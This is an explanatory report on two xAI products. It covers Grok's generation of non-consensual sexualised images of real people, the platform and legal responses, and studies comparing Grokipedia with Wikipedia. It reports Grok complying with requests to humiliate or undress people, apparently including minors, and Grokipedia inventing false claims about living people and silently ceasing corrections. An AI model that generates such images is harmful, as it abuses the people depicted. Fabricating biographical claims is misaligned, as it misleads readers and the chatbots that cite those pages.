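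X often failed to act on reports of these images. A 23-year-old student called Maddie told Bloomberg that strangers had used Grok to undress her in a photograph taken with her boyfriend. She and her friends reported the images and heard nothing. When she reported another post by one of the same users, X replied that it had found no violation of its rules. Blaming users also overlooks the fact that Grok made the images and published them from its own account. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) added that plain requests were enough to produce them, without any need to trick the chatbot.

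On 14 January Musk wrote that he knew of "literally zero" nude pictures of minors made by Grok. Nobody can test what he knew, and most of the pictures on X showed swimwear or underwear rather than nudity, but Grok had almost certainly made nude pictures of minors. Six days earlier, The Guardian's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) had reported that users of a dark web forum boasted of making topless images of girls aged 11 to 13 with Grok Imagine. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that identifies child abuse material online, confirmed that its analysts had found criminal imagery of children of those ages that appeared to come from the tool, a judgement based partly on the forum users' own claims.

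After the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that all options were open, including a ban on X, Musk wrote that the government wanted "any excuse for censorship". A ban would have silenced much lawful speech along with the abuse, but most critics wanted only for Grok to refuse, as its main rivals already did, to undress people who had not agreed to it.

### Did the restrictions work?

X restricted the @grok account's image generation to paying users on 9 January (Conger and colleagues date this to 8 January). The number of images then fell sharply. Paying users made 22% of the images in AI Forensics' sample before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. Non-paying users could still edit pictures in Grok's app, on its website, and with a separate button on X.

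X announced a more substantial restriction on 14 January. The Grok account would no longer edit images to show real people in revealing clothing, even for paying users. X would also block users from generating such images in places where they were illegal, according to DW. AI Forensics found that the share of @grok images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half in late December to under 10% on 13 and 14 January. Since that measurement began before the announcement, X had probably already tightened its filters. Afterwards Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis, though Conger and colleagues saw it produce images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits instead.

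The private chatbot still produced sexualised images. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes a test in which nine Reuters reporters submitted clothed photographs of themselves and one another to Grok and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often saying that the person had not consented. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests. In 17 of those cases, the reporters had told it that they would use the picture to degrade the person. In a second round, on 27 and 28 January, it complied with 29 of 43. The drop from 82% to 67% is too small, on so few requests, to prove that xAI had changed anything. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every one of the same or nearly identical requests.

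On 19 March xAI restricted Imagine to paying subscribers in the app and on the website as well. A payment record makes an abuser easier to trace, but it doesn't show whether the person in a photograph has consented.

By June, researchers had told WIRED that filters added since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, as IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported. Users were also complaining about the tighter moderation, which is perhaps the best sign that the filters had some effect. But xAI had not cleared away the older deepfakes. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that WIRED still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official on Grok's website.

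### What the law had achieved by December 2026

In the United States, the Take It Down Act's removal duty took effect in May 2026, after the wave had passed. The act deals with intimate images, and the Reuters reporters avoided asking for nudity or sex acts because those could fall under it. It may not cover a bikini picture made to humiliate someone, so whether it applies to most of the wave's images is uncertain. Canadian MPs faced the same problem when they amended a criminal bill in spring 2026 to cover "nearly nude" images. They rejected a further proposal on humiliating contexts such as transparent swimwear or painted-on bruises.

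Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer who represents victims of online sex crimes, saw another way to hold the company responsible. Section 230, the American law that shields platforms from liability for what users post, may not protect a company whose own system creates the image. Several lawsuits depend on arguments of this kind:

- Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on 15 January. She said users had made sexualised images from her photographs, including one of her as a child.
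- Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in California in March over child sexual abuse images that a Grok user had made from pictures of them. They want a court order as well as damages.
- The city of Baltimore sued the same month under consumer protection law.
- Jess Asato, a British Labour MP, sued in June for misuse of private information.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January into whether xAI had broken state law. SpaceX, by then xAI's owner, put the possible legal costs connected with Grok at more than €460 million in the filing for its stock market listing, Clubic reported.

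Canada's privacy commissioner went furthest among the regulators, finding in June 2026 that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law. Privacy law suits these cases well because using someone's photograph without permission can be unlawful regardless of how much clothing the person wears in the altered version.

In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January. The government said the same day that it would bring into force an offence of creating such images. Unlike the American act, the offence applies even if the images are not shared. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. It was still publishing updates on the Grok investigation in October.

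The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which obliges very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. It had not reached a decision by 3 December. The Commission had fined X €120 million for breaching transparency rules, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*, so that fine did not result from the deepfakes. It is unclear how much of Grok the act covers. AI Forensics wrote in January that the act did not apply to Grok's separate app and website, where the worst material was. Vergnolle, who studied the legal and technical links between the services, argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and that X should have assessed it. None of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item".

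An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it hadn't yet enforced the one it already had. One advantage of the ban is that it targets the tool itself, whereas the older Digital Services Act reaches Grok only through its connection to X.

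## How does Grokipedia differ from Wikipedia, and whom has it influenced?

Musk had quarrelled for years with Wikipedia, which volunteers write and edit, before xAI built a rival to it. In 2022 he argued that it was "losing its objectivity", and in December 2024 he told his followers to stop donating to "Wokepedia". His main complaint was that Wikipedia's editors accept established news outlets as reliable sources, and he wrote that this makes the encyclopedia "an extension of legacy media propaganda". At a conference in September 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, called Wikipedia "so biased, it's a constant war" and suggested that xAI publish Grok's store of knowledge as "Grokipedia". Musk announced the project at the end of that month.

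### Is Wikipedia biased?

Research supports a milder version of the complaint. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) reviews earlier studies that found Wikipedia neutral overall but less so on politics. Many of its articles on US politics slant one way or the other, and the direction has changed over the years. David Rozado, writing in 2024 for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, found a mild to moderate tendency to describe right-of-centre public figures more negatively than left-of-centre ones. Tone alone does not establish unfairness, since some people may have earned worse coverage. Editing also seems to correct some of the bias. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) cites evidence that Wikipedia articles with more revisions are less biased.

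Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and became one of its best-known critics, gave the new site a mixed verdict in *Grokipedia*, a review he wrote within two days of the launch. He gave the entry about himself a C. It contained an invented claim about his family's religion and summarised his dissertation three times. But he thought Grok's freedom to use many kinds of source gave the articles richer detail than Wikipedia's.

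Sanger also asked ChatGPT to rate the introductions of 11 pairs of articles on controversial subjects, from 1 (most neutral) to 5 (most biased). Wikipedia averaged 3.5 and Grokipedia 2.1. He warned readers not to treat this as a scientific study, partly because he had originally picked the subjects to illustrate Wikipedia's bias. The scores also depend on his prompt, which counted an article as biased if it took a side on any prominently debated question. Wikipedia received its only 5 for an article that said alternative medicine lacks biological plausibility. Wikipedia's rule is to present views in proportion and not to exaggerate fringe ones, so its editors would consider that statement correct. Some of the dispute over Wikipedia's politics is about whether an encyclopedia should stay neutral between mainstream science and its opponents.

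### How xAI made Grokipedia

Grokipedia began largely as a content fork, a separate work that starts from a copy of another work's text. *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia* (Tuquero, 2025), published by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reported Musk's description of the method on a podcast four days after the launch. Musk said his team had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's top million articles and "add, modify and delete", using whatever it could find on the public internet. Wikipedia's licence permits this if the copier credits the source and offers the adapted text on the same terms.

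Grokipedia opened with 885,279 articles, about 12% as many as English Wikipedia, and had over six million by August 2026. The first batch covered popular subjects. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) calculated that the Wikipedia versions of those articles drew 69% of English Wikipedia's page views in October 2025. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) found that Grok was more likely to rewrite an article if it had many references or if Wikipedia's editors had recently been undoing each other's changes, and that it tended to leave the most viewed pages as they were.

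Anyone can change most Wikipedia articles, and anyone else can reverse the change. A public history records both, next to a page where editors argue about them. On Grokipedia, registered readers submit suggestions through a form, and Grok accepts or rejects them. DiResta and Robertson (2026) report in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that the median suggestion in the first months received a decision in roughly three minutes, a figure from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The Tow Center also found that Grok, which wrote the articles and approved changes to them, was suggesting changes itself, and that by about the turn of the year its suggestions outnumbered those from people.

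### What Grok copied and what it cited

Triedman and Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech downloaded 99.8% of Grokipedia in the three days after it opened and matched its articles to Wikipedia's by title. They measured similarity with software that turns passages into lists of numbers, giving similar numbers to passages with similar meanings. The articles that carried Wikipedia's licence notice, 56% of the total, were on average 90% similar to the originals, and the rest were 77% similar. Grok had also copied some of the rest, without credit. One of these, on an Indian power station, repeated Wikipedia's grammatical error "Commissioned on 1996".

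The two encyclopedias differ more in their citations. Wikipedia's editors keep a list that rates sources they often argue about, and Triedman and Mantzarlis used it to compare the two:

| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
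| Citations of Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum | 0 | 42 |
| Citations of Infowars | 0 | 34 |

The Stormfront figure, which made headlines, amounts to about one citation in a million. The blacklist row is more informative, though it relies on the judgement of the editors Musk accuses of bias. Triedman also does contract work for an arm of the foundation that runs Wikipedia, which he disclosed. He and Mantzarlis therefore repeated the comparison with outside credibility ratings. Sources in the lowest band made up 0.03% of Grokipedia's citations, three times their share of Wikipedia's. In Grokipedia's favour, 19 of its 100 most-cited websites were academic, compared with two of Wikipedia's.

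Grokipedia's weak sources cluster in sensitive articles. DiResta, in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, quotes an analysis that found nearly 22% of Grokipedia's entries on controversial subjects cited a blacklisted source, compared with 2% of Wikipedia's. She found that the entry on vaccines and autism prominently featured discredited researchers with retracted papers and did not make clear that vaccines do not cause autism.

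*How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) compared 17,790 pairs of articles, drawn from Wikipedia's 20,000 most-edited pages. The Grokipedia articles fell into two groups, near copies and articles that Grok had heavily rewritten. A version of the study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026) reported that Grok had heavily rewritten 66% of the articles. These articles were longer and had fewer references for their length.

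Yasseri and Mohammadi also scored each cited news outlet for its political leaning. Articles that nearly copied Wikipedia's showed almost no shift. In the rewritten articles, Grokipedia's sources were further right than Wikipedia's, especially on religion and history, but still left of centre on average. The researchers suspected that xAI had caused the shift deliberately, but acknowledged that they could not check because the company has not published Grokipedia's prompts. The shift could also have happened without a deliberate decision. Sanger complains that Wikipedia bars most ordinary conservative outlets as sources, so any writer who ignored that rule would probably cite more of them.

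### Is Grokipedia further to the right?

Three studies examined the wording of the articles as well as their sources. *Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?* (Eibl, Coppolillo and colleagues, 2026) compared six pairs of articles, a very small sample, on contested American subjects including abortion, gun control and immigration. A program trained on newspaper articles scored every sentence from left (0) to right (1). Most articles in both encyclopedias scored left of centre, but Grokipedia's was further right on all six subjects. Grokipedia also placed right-leaning sentences nearer the top of the page, where more people read them.

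Vlahos and colleagues used 1,394 pairs of Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles about people who had served in governments around the world. They asked four language models, Claude, DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok, to rate each article from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour. Across the four models, 39% of ratings of Grokipedia's articles indicated some bias, compared with 29.7% for Wikipedia's. Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and more negative about those from parties that support gay rights. Wikipedia's articles favoured politicians from parties that support gay rights, which gives Musk's complaint some support.

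Koch and Posztos found a more complicated pattern in the biographies of American politicians, using a program to estimate, sentence by sentence, whether the author supported conservatives or liberals. In February 2026, 89% of 572 Republican biographies read as more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. Among Democrats the figure was 53%, and the average hardly differed between the two sites. They also compared the text with the congressional voting records of 1,022 politicians. More conservative politicians had more conservative biographies on both sites, but the relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia. The most liberal politicians' biographies read as more liberal there than on Wikipedia. Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician the way that person's supporters would.

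They also looked for signs that Musk's own interests shaped the articles. His political action committee had spent at least $100,000 in the races of 27 Republicans in the sample. Grokipedia's biographies of these candidates shifted about as far right as those of 31 Republicans in comparable races, with any difference within the margin of error. This is some evidence against Musk using the encyclopedia to help his candidates, but it reveals little about how Grokipedia covers Musk himself. NBC News found that his entry omitted his gesture at President Trump's 2025 inauguration, which many viewers took for a Nazi salute. Wikipedia covers the gesture.

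All three studies place Grokipedia to the right of Wikipedia on average, but none found it to be the far-right encyclopedia that some early press coverage described. These averages don't rule out bad individual articles, and in November 2025 The Guardian found entries that praised white nationalists and presented the Holocaust denier David Irving as a symbol of resistance to censorship.

### Can a language model judge bias?

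These studies depend on software that makes crude mistakes. Eibl and colleagues' program classified one sentence about the Sandy Hook school shooting as left-leaning. The sentence reports that the shooting killed 20 children and six adults and renewed calls for federal action. Koch and Posztos compare two sentences about Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio. Wikipedia's states that he signed the "Heartbeat Bill", which bans abortion once a doctor can detect cardiac activity in the embryo. Grokipedia's states the same fact but opens with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". Their program put the probability that the author supports conservatives at almost zero for Wikipedia's sentence and almost one for Grokipedia's, although the added phrase describes DeWine accurately. Koch and Posztos concede that their program cannot distinguish taking a side from describing someone who has.

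The four models that Vlahos and colleagues used gave very different estimates of how much bias there was. Claude rated only 25% of articles neutral and DeepSeek 86.9%, and all four gave the same rating in just 24% of cases. The headline figure of 39% therefore depends on the choice of model. The ranking of the two encyclopedias depends less on that choice, because all four models, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, though the gap was smallest in Grok's ratings. Removing Wikipedia's definition of neutrality from the prompt changed few ratings, so that definition does not by itself explain why Wikipedia was rated less biased.

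The models could still share a bias, because most of them learned from similar text, including Wikipedia, and may treat its tone as neutral. Vlahos and colleagues did not compare the ratings with human ones. Koch and Posztos did a check without a language model, counting phrases typical of Republican speeches in Congress. These phrases were more common in Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans than in Wikipedia's, but not in its biographies of Democrats. Since this simpler method gives the same pattern, the rightward difference is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

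### Errors and merits

None of these measurements shows whether an article is true. The evidence on accuracy comes from people who checked individual entries. Tuquero found that Grok had copied Wikipedia's article on the singer Feist and added that her father died in May 2021, citing a 2017 ranking of Canadian indie songs. The entry for "Monday" was a 96% match with Wikipedia's but had dropped all 22 references. PolitiFact withdrew another of its examples, about the Nobel Prize ceremony, because Grokipedia had been right.

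In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026), Bill Adair, the journalist who founded PolitiFact, checked both encyclopedias' entries about him. Wikipedia's has 700 words and no errors. Grokipedia's has 5,600 words, and he counted 32 errors in it, including a claim that he won an award he never received. It also explains PolitiFact's rating scale eight times. A second Grokipedia entry merges him with a baseball manager of the same name who died in 2002.

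Adair gave Grokipedia's writing a D but thought Wikipedia's editors could learn from its research, because Grok had found details in obscure online sources and could add balance to articles that needed it. Wikipedia's entry on Adair, for example, contains no criticism of his work. DiResta and Robertson also wrote that Grokipedia has many thorough, well-structured articles, and that an AI-assisted encyclopedia with people involved could cover more than Wikipedia does.

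Others who checked their own entries found a similar mixture. Savage (2026) reports in *Grokipedia's Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)* that the basic facts of his career as a New York Times reporter were correct, but that Grok had added falsehoods with a conservative slant. DiResta's entry originally made the false claim that her research team had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. These people know their subject better than any outside checker, but they are not a random sample, and people with bad entries have more reason to write about them.

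### Who reads it, and which chatbots cite it?

Few people visited Grokipedia directly once the novelty had passed. The traffic analyst Similarweb estimated over 460,000 American visits on 28 October 2025 and about 35,000 a day two weeks later. Clicks from Google's search results then rose, by one estimate, from 19 in November to about 3.2 million a month by January 2026. In early February the site's rankings fell sharply, and Wikipedia soon appeared above it in searches for the word "Grokipedia". Traffic later recovered and fell again, with another steep drop between August and September.

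DiResta and Robertson cite Similarweb's estimate that Grokipedia received 6.7 million visits in June 2026. They also cite Grokipedia's own counter, which shows over 83 million views of the Barack Obama article since the launch. At June's rate, the whole site would have received only about 60 million visits in nine months, so the counter probably includes automated requests.

People who never open Grokipedia can still encounter its text through chatbots. In January 2026 The Guardian reported that GPT-5.2, then ChatGPT's latest model, repeatedly cited Grokipedia in the newspaper's tests. The Verge reported the same month that Google's AI search features, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity also used it, mostly for obscure or very specific questions. Using it for such questions carries some risk because there may be few other pages to contradict a mistake. In an analysis published in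 March, the search-marketing company Ahrefs counted about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers, compared with roughly 25 million of Wikipedia.

If Grok copies an error from Wikipedia into Grokipedia, a chatbot that searches the web may cite both pages, making the error look independently confirmed. Errors that Grok adds can spread in a similar way if another website repeats them. Wikipedia's editors have told contributors not to use Grokipedia as a source, partly because they could end up citing a copy of their own work.

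Grokipedia could also influence AI models more slowly, through their training data. Wikipedia made up 3% of the weighted training mix for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, according to Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's *Epistemic Substitution* (2025). If developers also collect Grokipedia, a new model may learn the same claim from both. Developers usually filter out exact duplicates, but paraphrases are harder to catch. Yasseri and Mohammadi warn that AI-written encyclopedias could pass their biases to later models this way, but they do not show that this has happened.

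### The freeze of 2026

Grokipedia stopped changing in spring 2026. Grok stopped reviewing readers' suggestions around 24 April, and its own editing had ended by then. A bulk rewrite on 14 March had already damaged the public edit log, which ties each suggestion to a passage. When the rewrite removed a passage, the system relabelled the accepted suggestions tied to it as rejected.

xAI did not announce the halt. DiResta and Robertson noticed it after suggestions had sat unanswered for weeks, and tested the system with a fact nobody could dispute: SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. Grok did not respond. They then examined 34,519 pages with suggested edits and found no decisions from the previous three months and 13,002 suggestions still waiting. Of about 480 pages with archived copies from before and after 24 April, not one had changed. Thirteen volunteers, who between them had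 submitted over 40% of all human suggestions, had lost any means of correcting the site. So had anyone with a false biography, while chatbots could go on citing it.

Grok resumed editing in late September, and xAI released version 0.3 with a new homepage on 30 September. In November Adair still found many articles out of date.

### Has it changed what readers believe?

Apparently nobody has measured Grokipedia's influence on readers. The comparative studies analyzed the texts but did not test their effect on readers. Eibl and colleagues list opinion and trust among the questions for future work, and Yasseri and Mohammadi also list trust. Vlahos and colleagues write that their findings suggest the choice of encyclopedia affects political opinions, but their data cannot support that. Researchers could randomly assign people to read either the Grokipedia or the Wikipedia version of an article,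 then ask what they believe about its subject. The experiment would also need to include people who get the same claims from a chatbot, since they may not notice that the source was Grokipedia.
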